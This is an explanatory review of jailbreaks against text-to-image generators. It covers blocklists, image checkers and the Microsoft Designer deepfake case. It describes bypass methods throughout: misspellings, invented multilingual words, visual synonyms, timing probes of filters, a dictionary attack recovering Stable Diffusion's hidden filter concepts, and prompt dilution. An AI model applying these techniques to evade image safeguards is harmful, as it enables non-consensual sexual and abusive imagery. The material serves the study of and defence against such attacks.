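# Jailbreaks on text-to-image systems: how prompts got past each generation of safeguards

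## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safeguards sit

A text-to-image system turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. These systems reached the wider public in 2022 with DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and are now built into chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. The model that produces the picture is called the generator. The company running the service usually adds filters and other safeguards around the generator to block pictures the company does not want to produce. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the system to produce one of those pictures anyway.

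OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, lists test categories for unwanted images: sexual content, hate, gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and wrongdoing, plus a remainder that includes religious figures and compromising pictures of real people. The victims of sexual images are mostly women and girls. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) describes a study which found that explicit deepfake platforms targeted women in EU politics far more often than men. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks down child abuse images, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which age and gender were recorded. These figures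 don't measure how much of the harm began with a jailbreak, which a platform built for explicit deepfakes wouldn't require.

The safeguards can be explained without showing such pictures. Suppose a service's only rule is that no picture may show a cat. Similarly, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), which presented an early automated attack on image filters, added a filter against cats and dogs to DALL·E 2 so that it could include examples without upsetting readers.

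When a user of the cat-free service types "a cat asleep on a windowsill", what happens next depends on the generator. A survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that most published attacks and defences concern diffusion models, particularly Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so anyone can experiment on it.

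### From words to an embedding

The first step splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "cat" normally stays whole, while a rare one is split into pieces. Early versions of Stable Diffusion pass the tokens to the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that this encoder never replaces a strange word with an "unknown" marker but falls back on smaller and smaller units. Any string of letters, even nonsense, therefore becomes a sequence of tokens and has some effect on the image.

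The encoder turns the tokens into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together. CLIP learned which meanings are similar from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million of these pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for pictures and one for text. Each training batch contained 32,768 real pairs, but matching every picture with every text gave about a billion possible pairings. The training pushed the embeddings of the real pairs together and those of the wrong pairs apart.

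"Together" and "apart" refer to cosine similarity, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook, writes out for an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ as

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, and dividing by it means that only direction counts. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24/25, or 0.96, a close match. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, meaning no relation. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) changes neither result.

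CLIP learned from whatever text people put next to their pictures, so a text's embedding can be close to those of cat pictures even if the text doesn't contain the word "cat". The cat-free service can compare a finished picture's embedding with that of "cat" and refuse the picture if the similarity is above some threshold. An attacker can use the same calculation to check whether a reworded prompt has kept its meaning.

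### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. The developers take a training image and add random noise to it in steps until nothing of the image remains. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give the state after $t$ steps as

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from near 1 towards 0 as the steps go on. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction, over and over, on huge numbers of images.

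To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. A network predicts the noise in it, the system removes a portion, and the process repeats. Early models took about 1,000 such steps, and later methods skip many of them. Doing this on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the process to a compressed version of the image, called the latent. With a compression factor of 8, one of several tested, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent back into pixels in a single pass.

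The prompt influences every denoising step. Rombach and colleagues gave the network cross-attention layers, which compute how much each token's embedding should affect each region of the unfinished image. So "cat" shapes one part of the image and "windowsill" another.

On its own this pull is too weak to give sharp pictures that match their prompts. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference:

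$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy latent at the current step, $c$ is the embedded prompt and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The network with weights $\theta$ makes the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$, $w$ is the guidance strength, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the noise estimate that the system actually uses. The same formula in another order is easier to interpret:

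$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)+(1+w)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

The square bracket holds what the prompt adds to the prediction. With $w=0$ the system uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and with $w=2$ it triples the prompt's contribution. (Zhang and colleagues write $1+w$ as a single scale $\alpha$, so the same number can mean different strengths in different papers.) One network can make both predictions because Ho and Salimans blanked out the condition at random during training. Their experiments used category labels such as dog breeds, not sentences, and found that stronger guidance improved individual pictures but reduced the variety among them. *Generative Models* (2026), another textbook, lists GLIDE, DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted the method.

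The arithmetic can use more than two predictions. A developer could make a third with the prompt "cat" and subtract it, which is roughly how one family of safeguards works.

Newer generators depart from this process to different degrees. Flow-matching models predict a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that they also start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update. The image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o differs more. It is autoregressive, meaning it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts it with the diffusion model DALL·E. Checks on the prompt and the finished picture carry over directly to such a model, but safeguards that adjust the removal of noise do not.

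### Four places for a safeguard

The path from prompt to picture offers four places to step in.

| Where it acts | What the cat-free service does there | What the user gets if it works |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A prompt filter (a blocklist of words, a trained classifier or a language model) checks the text before generation starts | A refusal |
| The generation process | Extra guidance pushes each step away from "cat" | A picture without a cat |
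| The generator's weights | Concept erasure changes the network so that it no longer draws cats | A picture without a cat |
| The finished image | An image checker scores the picture before the user sees it | A refusal, sometimes in the form of a black image |

Researchers group the four safeguards differently. Zhang and colleagues separate external safeguards, which deal with the prompt before it reaches the model, from internal ones, which change the model's parameters or features. Zheng and colleagues separate safeguards that change the weights from those that don't, which puts extra guidance in the same group as the filters. Their grouping is more useful for open models, because anyone with the public code and weights can run the generator at home and leave out the prompt filter, the guidance and the image checker. A private copy of Stable Diffusion may therefore have no safeguards to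 jailbreak, unless someone has erased the unwanted concept from the weights.

Many people seem to use that freedom. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Wagner and Cetinić of 40.6 million images posted on Civitai, a site for sharing open models and their output. The share flagged as unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures cover only what people chose to post on one site, so they don't measure the rate for open models in general, but they explain why some researchers care so much about safeguards that keep working after a model is published.

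For a hosted service, where the company keeps the generator on its own machines, Li and colleagues write the whole arrangement as one function of the prompt $x$:

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}\bot & \text{if } F(x)=1\\ \bot & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x))=1\\ G(x) & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x))=0\end{cases}$$

$F$ is the prompt filter, $G$ is the generator, and $H$ is the image checker. $F$ and $H$ return 1 for a rejection, and $\bot$ stands for a refusal. Rejecting a prompt with $F$ uses little compute because no image exists yet, whereas rejecting an image with $H$ discards the result of a full generation.

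Guidance and erasure do not appear separately in this function because both change $G$. When $F$ or $H$ refuses a request, the attacker learns that the wording failed and can try another. A generator changed by guidance or erasure still returns a picture, such as one of an empty windowsill, so a person or program has to inspect it to find out that the attempt failed. $F$ and $G$ also usually process the same text with different encoders, and some attacks exploit this mismatch. Current commercial services are more elaborate than the formula and run several checks on text and images.

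### What makes a prompt adversarial

A prompt can easily get past $F$ and $H$ if it doesn't ask for a banned image. "A bicycle leaning on a wall" always passes the cat-free service's filters, but it is no use to anyone who wants a cat. "A cat asleep on a windowsill" describes the right picture, but the filter stops it.

Yang and colleagues define an adversarial prompt relative to a target prompt that the safeguards block. A prompt is adversarial if it gets past the safeguards and produces an image similar in visual meaning to the one the target would have produced. On the cat-free service, a description of a cat that never names the animal might meet both conditions.

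Earlier tools for fooling text classifiers addressed only the first condition, getting past the filter. One example, cited by Yang and colleagues, is TextBugger, which alters the important words of a text until a classifier mislabels it. A prompt altered this way may pass the filter, but the picture may no longer show the forbidden subject. In one test by Li and colleagues, an attack called DACA got 34% of its prompts past a trained text filter in front of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 2% to 9% of attempts counted as successes after an image classifier judged the results, depending on the classifier and the counting method.

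Attacks are therefore measured by two statistics. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that pass a filter, whatever the image then shows. The attack success rate is less exact because it also requires an image that breaks the rule, as judged by a person, a classifier or another model. Yang and colleagues guided their search by the cosine similarity between each new image and the text of the target prompt, and stopped when the score reached a threshold. A different threshold would change the number of prompts counted as successful.

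The two conditions also conflict, because a prompt further from the usual words for a cat is more likely to pass the filter but less likely to produce a cat. Most of the work in an attack goes into finding wordings that the filter doesn't detect but the generator still turns into a cat.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches depends on their access to the system. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. Gradients make the search efficient, but this level of access requires an open model or a position inside the company.

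Black-box attackers see only a system's output. They can work by repeated queries, sending a prompt, noting whether it returns a refusal or a picture, then rewording it and trying again. SneakyPrompt uses this approach and assumes an attacker who pays for each query and sees no embeddings or gradients from the service. Query fees limit the approach, as does the risk of detection, because a company that monitors its traffic can notice a long run of near-identical refused prompts.

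An attacker can also develop a prompt entirely on surrogate models, which are public models that stand in for the service's hidden ones. In this approach, called a transfer attack, the attacker submits only the finished prompt to the real system, hoping it works there too, so the company doesn't see the trial and error. Li and colleagues describe the weakness as overfitting, meaning that a prompt tuned closely to one surrogate may depend on quirks that the target does not share.

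Real attacks mix these approaches. SneakyPrompt queries the live service but also uses a text encoder on the attacker's own computer. For Stable Diffusion, this can be an exact copy because the encoder is public. DALL·E 2 used a version of CLIP that OpenAI had not released, so the attacker had to use a related public version that might behave differently. Yang and colleagues also considered people who reuse prompts that others have found. These people don't need to search, but a prompt that worked once may fail later because the generator starts from new random noise each time.

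An attack's success rate therefore means little unless we also know what access the attack needs. For a company with a closed generator, an attack that needs no queries and has a modest success rate may be more worrying than one that has a very high rate but needs the model's weights, which outsiders do not have.

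## Keyword blocklists and the descriptions they miss

The simplest prompt filter is a blocklist, a stored list of words and phrases that the service refuses to illustrate. The program first puts the prompt into a standard form, usually by changing capitals to lower case and removing punctuation. It then cuts the text at the spaces and looks up each word in the list. If any word matches an entry, the service sends back a refusal and the generator never runs. With $W(x)$ for the set of words in a prompt $x$ and $B$ for the list, the filter $F$ is

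$$F(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } W(x)\cap B\neq\varnothing\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the cat-free service's blocklist contains only the word "cat". The service refuses "A CAT asleep on a windowsill" but accepts "two cats asleep on a windowsill", because "cats" is a different string. The developers can add "cats", "kitten", "tabby" and so on, or they can make the program search for the letters c-a-t anywhere in the prompt. The second approach catches "cats" and "tomcat", but it also refuses "a caterpillar on a leaf" and "a poster about education". Neither approach uses the meaning of the prompt.

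Services still had good reasons to start with blocklists. A lookup needs no trained model and takes almost no time. The rule is also easy to explain. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes a reporter's request for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Midjourney replied that the word "abortion" was banned, whereas DALL·E 2 replied only that the request might not follow its content policy. Innocent users and attackers alike can learn from Midjourney's reply exactly which word to change.

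A company can also change a list quickly. Midjourney blocked the word "arrest" after fake photos of Donald Trump's arrest spread online in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, after a trial of an early DALL·E 3, the company analysed more than 100,000 requests, found about 3,500 images containing public figures, and added names to its blocklist. But the early model sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had asked for by name. A list of names can't prevent that, so OpenAI also added a check on the finished image.

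### Timing the refusals of DALL·E 2

Companies rarely say how their filters work, but outsiders can time them. A word lookup should take less time than a check by a neural network, and both should take less than generating an image and then inspecting it. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) used these timing differences to look for a blocklist in DALL·E 2.

They collected 25 words that DALL·E 2 refused, including the names of political leaders, and paired each with a misspelling that changed at least one letter. For the cat-free service, a pair would be "cat" and "c4t". They alternated between the two versions, so that a busy moment on OpenAI's servers would not affect only one of them, and took the median response time for each. The paper reports five requests per pair and 100 in total, which doesn't match 25 pairs, but either way each median comes from only a few timings.

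DALL·E 2 still refused the original words faster, every one within 0.25 seconds. It refused every misspelling too, but always took longer than 0.25 seconds, and the times varied much more. A t-test on the two groups gave $t(48)=-8.31$, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 0.1% of the time.

Changing a letter barely changes what a person understands, so the fast check must depend on exact spelling, as a blocklist does. The late refusals point to at least one more check. Timing can't identify that check, but Villa and colleagues guess that it compares the prompt's CLIP embedding with those of banned topics, since computing an embedding takes longer than a lookup and the time would vary more with server load. Timing doesn't directly reveal the blocked words either, although an attacker could use it to test suspected words one by one.

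All 25 misspellings got past the blocklist, but none produced a picture. An attacker would still have learned which check had stopped the prompt. Villa and colleagues point out that random delays would not hide this for long, because someone who repeats a request often enough can compare the shortest response times. They suggest delaying each refusal by a time drawn from the service's successful requests. They also suggest storing refused prompts for a while and rejecting repeats at once, so a second "c4t" would be refused as quickly as "cat".

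### Invented and mixed-language words

Misspellings still resemble the banned word, but in 2022 researchers found strings that made DALL·E 2 produce recognisable pictures of a subject without looking like any English word for it.

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, started from the system's known difficulty with writing text inside pictures. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and got a picture with gibberish on it. When they typed parts of the gibberish back in as prompts, one string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced birds. Another produced bugs or pests in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Many strings produced nothing consistent, and finding a dependable one took a lot of trial and error. They still warned that such prompts might get around text filters.

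They guessed that the bird string had an embedding close to that of "bird". Millière (2022) suggested a possible reason in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. CLIP's tokenizer splits the gibberish into pieces that begin like Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. If this is right, DALL·E 2 had learned from captions to associate certain word fragments with birds, and the fragments kept some of that association in the gibberish, so the model had no secret language.

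Millière then built strings on purpose by joining pieces of the words for one thing in several languages. "Farpapmaripterling", made from the Italian, French, Spanish and German words for a butterfly, produced butterflies in DALL·E 2, even inside ordinary English sentences. A second technique relied on a general resemblance to real words instead of pieces of them. Invented names that looked like Latin species names produced pictures of living things, and one that sounded German produced views of a village. This technique offers little control, and Millière considered it a smaller threat.

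The evidence is sample pictures, with no success rates. Some strings failed on other models. The butterfly word produced mushrooms in DALL·E mini, a separate, smaller system, although another string built from three of the same four words worked in both. But a blocklist of English words contains none of these strings, and nobody can list them all in advance. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MacPrompt* that mixed-language words could still get past text filters placed in front of Stable Diffusion.

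One drastic fix is to reverse the list and accept only prompts whose words all appear in a large multilingual dictionary. Millière noted that this would stop all invented words, but it would also refuse many proper names and every typo. Millière also suggested letting the system generate the image, finding the words whose embeddings lie closest to it, and running the blocklist on those words. Odd spellings in the prompt would then make no difference, but the system would have to generate an image even for requests it refused.

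### Visual synonyms

A keyword blocklist cannot stop a prompt made entirely of ordinary words. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* uses the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words that can produce content OpenAI wants to restrict, and gives the example of "red liquid" for "blood". The two can look exactly the same in a picture, although a reader would not confuse the phrases. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 3 were prone to this problem. It described the problem as a weakness of input classifiers in general, including filters more advanced than a word list, and as a reason to use several layers of protection.

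Researchers at Google, Harvard, the industry group MLCommons and other institutions ran a competition from July to October 2023 that produced the largest public collection of such prompts written by people. The competition, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), asked the public for prompts that look safe but produce unsafe images. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made which. If a picture was harmful, they could submit it, name the trick they had used and rewrite the prompt to say plainly what the picture showed. Five professional raters judged each submission, and the participant earned a fifth of a point for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

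In this first round, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Participants said they had used visual similarity in 210 submissions (14%), but at least three of the five raters applied that label to only 87. Participants reported no particular trick for half of the submissions. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the 6,105 prompts from all four rounds, 3,748 of them unique, and identified visual similarity as one of seven strategies. They found it mostly in prompts written to get around a filter, whereas vague wording, the most frequent strategy, also occurs in ordinary use.

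The first-round study compared raters' judgments of each prompt with those of five automatic text classifiers. A majority of raters did not consider 731 of the submitted prompts safe, but the classifiers passed 504 of these, or 69%. The classifiers most often missed prompts that relied on coded language or visual similarity, or that targeted people for their sexual orientation, although a person can often guess the intent of such prompts.

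The 69% figure doesn't estimate how often the classifiers fail in daily use, because people submitted prompts that had already produced bad pictures. The study also tested trained classifiers, so it didn't measure how a blocklist would have done. Raters and classifiers agreed that 657 of the prompts were safe, but 64% of those still came with an image that the raters judged unsafe. Any text check could have stopped those images only by refusing prompts that both people and software had found safe.

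### Counting the descriptions of a cat

The cat ban shows how quickly descriptions multiply. Suppose an attacker describes four visible features of a cat: its ears, its whiskers, its eyes and the way it curls up. If there are ten ways to phrase each, then taking one phrasing per feature gives

$$10\times10\times10\times10=10{,}000$$

descriptions, and the word "cat" is in none of them. A fifth feature raises the number to 100,000. Many of these prompts will produce a fox or an odd-looking dog. But if only one in a hundred produces a cat, 100 working descriptions remain, and the attacker needs one.

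The 10,000 descriptions are built from only 40 phrases, so the developers don't have to list every description. Banning the ten phrases about whiskers would block all of them, but it would also block prompts for seals, walruses and many portraits of old men. Each phrase is harmless on its own, and a blocklist that checks one entry at a time can't block the phrases only when they are combined.

A more careful rule would refuse a prompt only when it contains a listed phrase for all four features. If the developers have listed nine of the ten phrasings for each feature, this rule catches $9^4=6{,}561$ of the 10,000 descriptions and misses 3,439, about a third. A rule that refuses any prompt containing even one listed phrase would miss only the description built from the four unlisted phrasings. But it would also refuse many harmless prompts, because the 36 listed phrases are ordinary ways to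 describe ears, whiskers, eyes and curling up.

The exact figures mean little, because not every feature has ten descriptions and some features are much more telling than others, but the trade-off does not depend on those figures.

### Innocent words on the list

Midjourney's blocklist also got in the way of ordinary users. In February 2023, PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* relayed a report by MIT Technology Review that the service refused "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "mammary glands", "cervix" and several other anatomical terms. Midjourney sometimes temporarily locked out people who tried them. The company described the word ban as a temporary way to stop shocking and gory pictures.

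Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, had come across the ban when she wanted a cheerful picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. The Intercept reports that Midjourney allowed "liver" and "kidney". It also produced drawings of an antique instrument for "stethoscope", but refused "speculum", a basic tool for gynaecological examinations. The list thus mainly affected women's medicine. It also affected artists. Boucher, a Midjourney user, found that it included "bathing", which rules out the usual description of a subject that artists have painted for centuries.

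These bans didn't even stop the pictures Midjourney was worried about. Rockwell found that the service refused a medical phrase in its American spelling but accepted the British spelling, and returned images with nudity and injuries that had nothing to do with medicine. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies restrict prompts because it is the cheapest and quickest option, and that this produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

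False positives matter a lot because most people on a service aren't trying to break its rules. If one prompt in 1,000 on the cat-free service is for a cat, and the list wrongly refuses one in 100 of the others, then out of 100,000 prompts it refuses at most 100 for cats and about 1,000 for other things. Violations on a real service can be rarer than that. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that early users had made over 3 million images, and that OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. These images had already passed the text filters and the users were a selected group, so the figures don't give a blocklist's error rate, but they suggest that few of those users were a problem.

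As one remedy, a study described by the University of Chicago recommends that services publish their banned terms, explain their decisions and, where they can, give warnings instead of refusals. Publishing the list would save attackers some guessing, but that seems a modest loss because they can easily find descriptions that contain no listed word.

Midjourney instead replaced its word list with an AI moderator in version 5.1, The Decoder reports. The moderator considered words in context, so innocent prompts could include "arrest" again. It quickly scanned prompts for violations, and users could appeal a refusal to a more powerful model. Because appeals were expensive to review, the company limited unsuccessful ones to 25 a day. It hoped that innocent prompts would have "an almost 100% chance" of getting through.

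### The Microsoft Designer case

OpenAI kept its blocklists for DALL·E 3 but used them alongside trained prompt classifiers and checks on the finished image. Microsoft's free image tool, Designer, also used DALL·E 3.

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread on X. They drew more than 27 million views before their suspension, according to OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024). 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft's Designer to make such pictures of celebrities. Designer and DALL·E 3 both had technical barriers against explicit images, but VentureBeat reported that some users had got around them with the wording of their prompts.

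Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the images "alarming and terrible". He told NBC News that the company had to "move fast" on guardrails, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. Microsoft added protections to Designer after 404 Media's report. It said it had been unable to reproduce the images, and DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reports that Microsoft's investigation could not confirm that the pictures on X came from Designer.

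None of these reports establishes which check failed, so the case can't be blamed on a blocklist alone. Some of the layers that OpenAI describes belong to ChatGPT, and Designer may not have had equivalents. The reporting does indicate that people in a chat group, with no access to the model's weights, worked together to find wordings that a large company's filters let through. Neowin later reported that Microsoft had blocked more prompts in Designer, a few days after one of its employees had again warned that the tool's guardrails didn't work.

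## Checking the finished image: Stable Diffusion's filter and its successors

A service that checks the picture instead of the prompt doesn't need to anticipate every way of describing banned content. Millière's invented word for a butterfly still produces a butterfly, and a checker that recognises butterflies can block it. Visual synonyms, such as red paint for blood, should fail too. The checker may be unable to tell the two apart, but the company probably wants to stop any picture that looks like blood. The attacker now has to fool a second model, and can influence its input only indirectly, through the generator.

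Researchers know more about Stable Diffusion's image checker than about any other, because its code is public. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI announced a "Safety Classifier" that was on by default and had parameters users could readily adjust. The company didn't explain how the classifier worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked that out from the code for version 1.4.

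### Seventeen stored concepts

After the generator finishes a picture, the checker runs it through CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. It then calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 stored ones. Each stored embedding came from a word or short phrase that the developers had put through CLIP's text encoder, and each has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

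Three further embeddings, the "special care" concepts, make the check stricter. With $v$ for the picture's embedding, $c_i$ for the stored concepts and $\tau_i$ for their thresholds, the checker rejects the picture if

$$\max_i\,\big[\cos(v,c_i)-\tau_i+a\big]>0$$

Here $a$ is normally 0, but it rises to 0.01 if the picture is close enough to any special care concept. Suppose the cat-free service stores "cat" with a threshold of 0.19 and treats "kitten" as a special care concept. A picture that scores 0.185 for "cat" passes unless it also exceeds the threshold for "kitten". In that case, the checker adds 0.01 and refuses the picture, because the total of 0.195 is above 0.19.

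These thresholds are low on a scale where 1 means identical because CLIP rarely gives a picture and a text very similar embeddings. In SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues accepted an image as a match for its target prompt once their similarity reached 0.26. The checker therefore has to separate forbidden pictures from harmless ones within a narrow range of scores.

### Recovering the hidden words

The code contained the 17 embeddings but not the words they represented. According to natolambert's proposed addition to the model's documentation, *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

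Rando and colleagues recovered the words behind the filter's stored embeddings with a dictionary attack, a standard way to find weak passwords when only scrambled copies are available. The attacker runs CLIP's text encoder on every likely word and looks for an embedding whose similarity to a stored one is 1. The team combined the 10,000 most common English words with lists of swear words, body parts and popular Reddit forums. One rented graphics card processed them all in about a minute. CLIP embeddings are easier to crack than scrambled passwords because near misses also score high, so a single word can reveal part of a longer phrase.

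The attack recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and the best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. Someone later pointed the team to a list that confirmed the results. It was in an obscure online repository belonging to LAION, a group that publishes open training data.

All 17 concepts were sexual. The checker did not look for violence or gore, which explained why the team's violent prompts had gone through. The three special care concepts described children, but they only tightened the check for sexual content, so violent pictures of children also passed.

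Rando and colleagues argued that the secrecy had done more harm than good. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion could have added its own violence filter if it had known that the supplied filter didn't check for violence. A secret list of blocked concepts could also conceal censorship. The team wanted developers to document their filters, keep a public record of known failures, as the security industry does for software, and name a contact for reporting new ones. Stability AI had given researchers early access to the model but didn't add the filter to that release until three days before the public launch.

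The developers told Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect and that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language. The researchers thought this was a fair point but not a sufficient one. The secrecy did very little to protect against attackers, who could recover the words in a minute. Anyone who typed a violent prompt would have found the filter's largest gap without knowing the words.

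### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

The checker also blocked pictures that broke no rule. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, though none was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the term "nsfw" (not safe for work), which was one of the 17 concepts. The checker also flagged some abstract images. These errors would have been hard to predict from the list of concepts, but the team didn't search for them systematically, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

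Adjusting the thresholds can't fix both kinds of error. Boykis (2022) quotes a code comment that a stronger filter will also block more benign images, and notes that the setting depended on human judgement. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) evaluated images with other classifiers because this filter had a high false positive rate.

Even within its narrow remit, the checker did worse on the kind of picture it was there to check. *UnsafeBench* (2024) compared eight image classifiers on about 10,000 pictures that people had labelled. For sexual content, Stable Diffusion's checker had an F1 score of 0.833 on real images from the web and 0.727 on AI-generated ones. (F1 combines missed images and false alarms into one number, and 1 means no errors of either kind.)

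### Dilution

The most general way past the checker, which Rando and colleagues called prompt dilution, works without knowing which concepts are blocked. CLIP summarises the whole picture in one embedding, so adding unrelated detail moves the embedding away from the forbidden subject. On the cat-free service, a user would replace "a cat" with a request for a crowded street with shops, bicycles, a tram and a poster of a cat. The cat would still be in the picture but would account for less of the embedding. One of the team's prompts, which put a forbidden subject inside a larger street scene, got past the checker about half the time.

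A simplified model shows how quickly the score can fall. Suppose a picture contains $k$ things, each represented by a vector of length 1, and these vectors are all perpendicular, meaning the things are unrelated. The picture's embedding is their sum, scaled back to length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length $\sqrt{k}$, so

$$v=\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_k}{\sqrt{k}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\cos(v,e_1)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

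If $e_1$ represents the cat, a picture of a cat alone scores 1. The score falls to 0.5 when the picture contains four things, including the cat, to 0.408 with six, and to 0.378 with seven. A checker with a threshold of 0.4 therefore starts missing the cat when the picture contains seven things.

The attacker pays for this with a less prominent cat. If the cat counts twice as much as each of the other things, its score is

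$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+(k-1)}}$$

and the checker still catches it among 20 other things. The method works best when the forbidden subject is a minor part of the scene, which may not be the picture the attacker wanted.

Real embeddings are messier, but measurements show the same tendency. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects a photograph contained, the less similar it was to the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity was no higher than for images of random noise. (The crossing point in the example above falls within this range by coincidence, since 0.4 was an arbitrary choice.) Position also matters. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to the edge removed "dog" from the highly ranked concepts in a decomposition of the embedding.

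Dilution nevertheless did poorly when Yang and colleagues tested it against the same checker in their SneakyPrompt evaluation. The example prompts from Rando and colleagues succeeded 33.30% of the time when run once and 23.51% when run repeatedly. These percentages are rough because Yang and colleagues used only the few published examples. People write diluted prompts by hand, which makes the method hard to reproduce on a large scale.

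A low rate per attempt is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can run the same prompt again. If every attempt had an independent 23.51% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

$$1-(1-0.2351)^{10}\approx0.93$$

The attempts wouldn't be fully independent in practice, since some prompts are better than others.

### OpenAI's checker for DALL·E 3

Rando and colleagues suggested cutting a picture into its components and checking each one separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. In 2023, OpenAI took a related approach to checking DALL·E 3's images for "racy" content, its term for nudity and sexual content. The checker also used CLIP's image encoder, unchanged, to produce an embedding of each picture. A small additional model, trained on examples of racy and harmless pictures, then turned that embedding into a safety score, without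 comparing it with the embeddings of chosen words.

The first training labels were poor because OpenAI had labelled each picture according to whether a text filter flagged its prompt, and prompts that looked unsafe often produced harmless pictures. So the company relabelled the data with a Microsoft image classifier, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to decide what score should count as racy.

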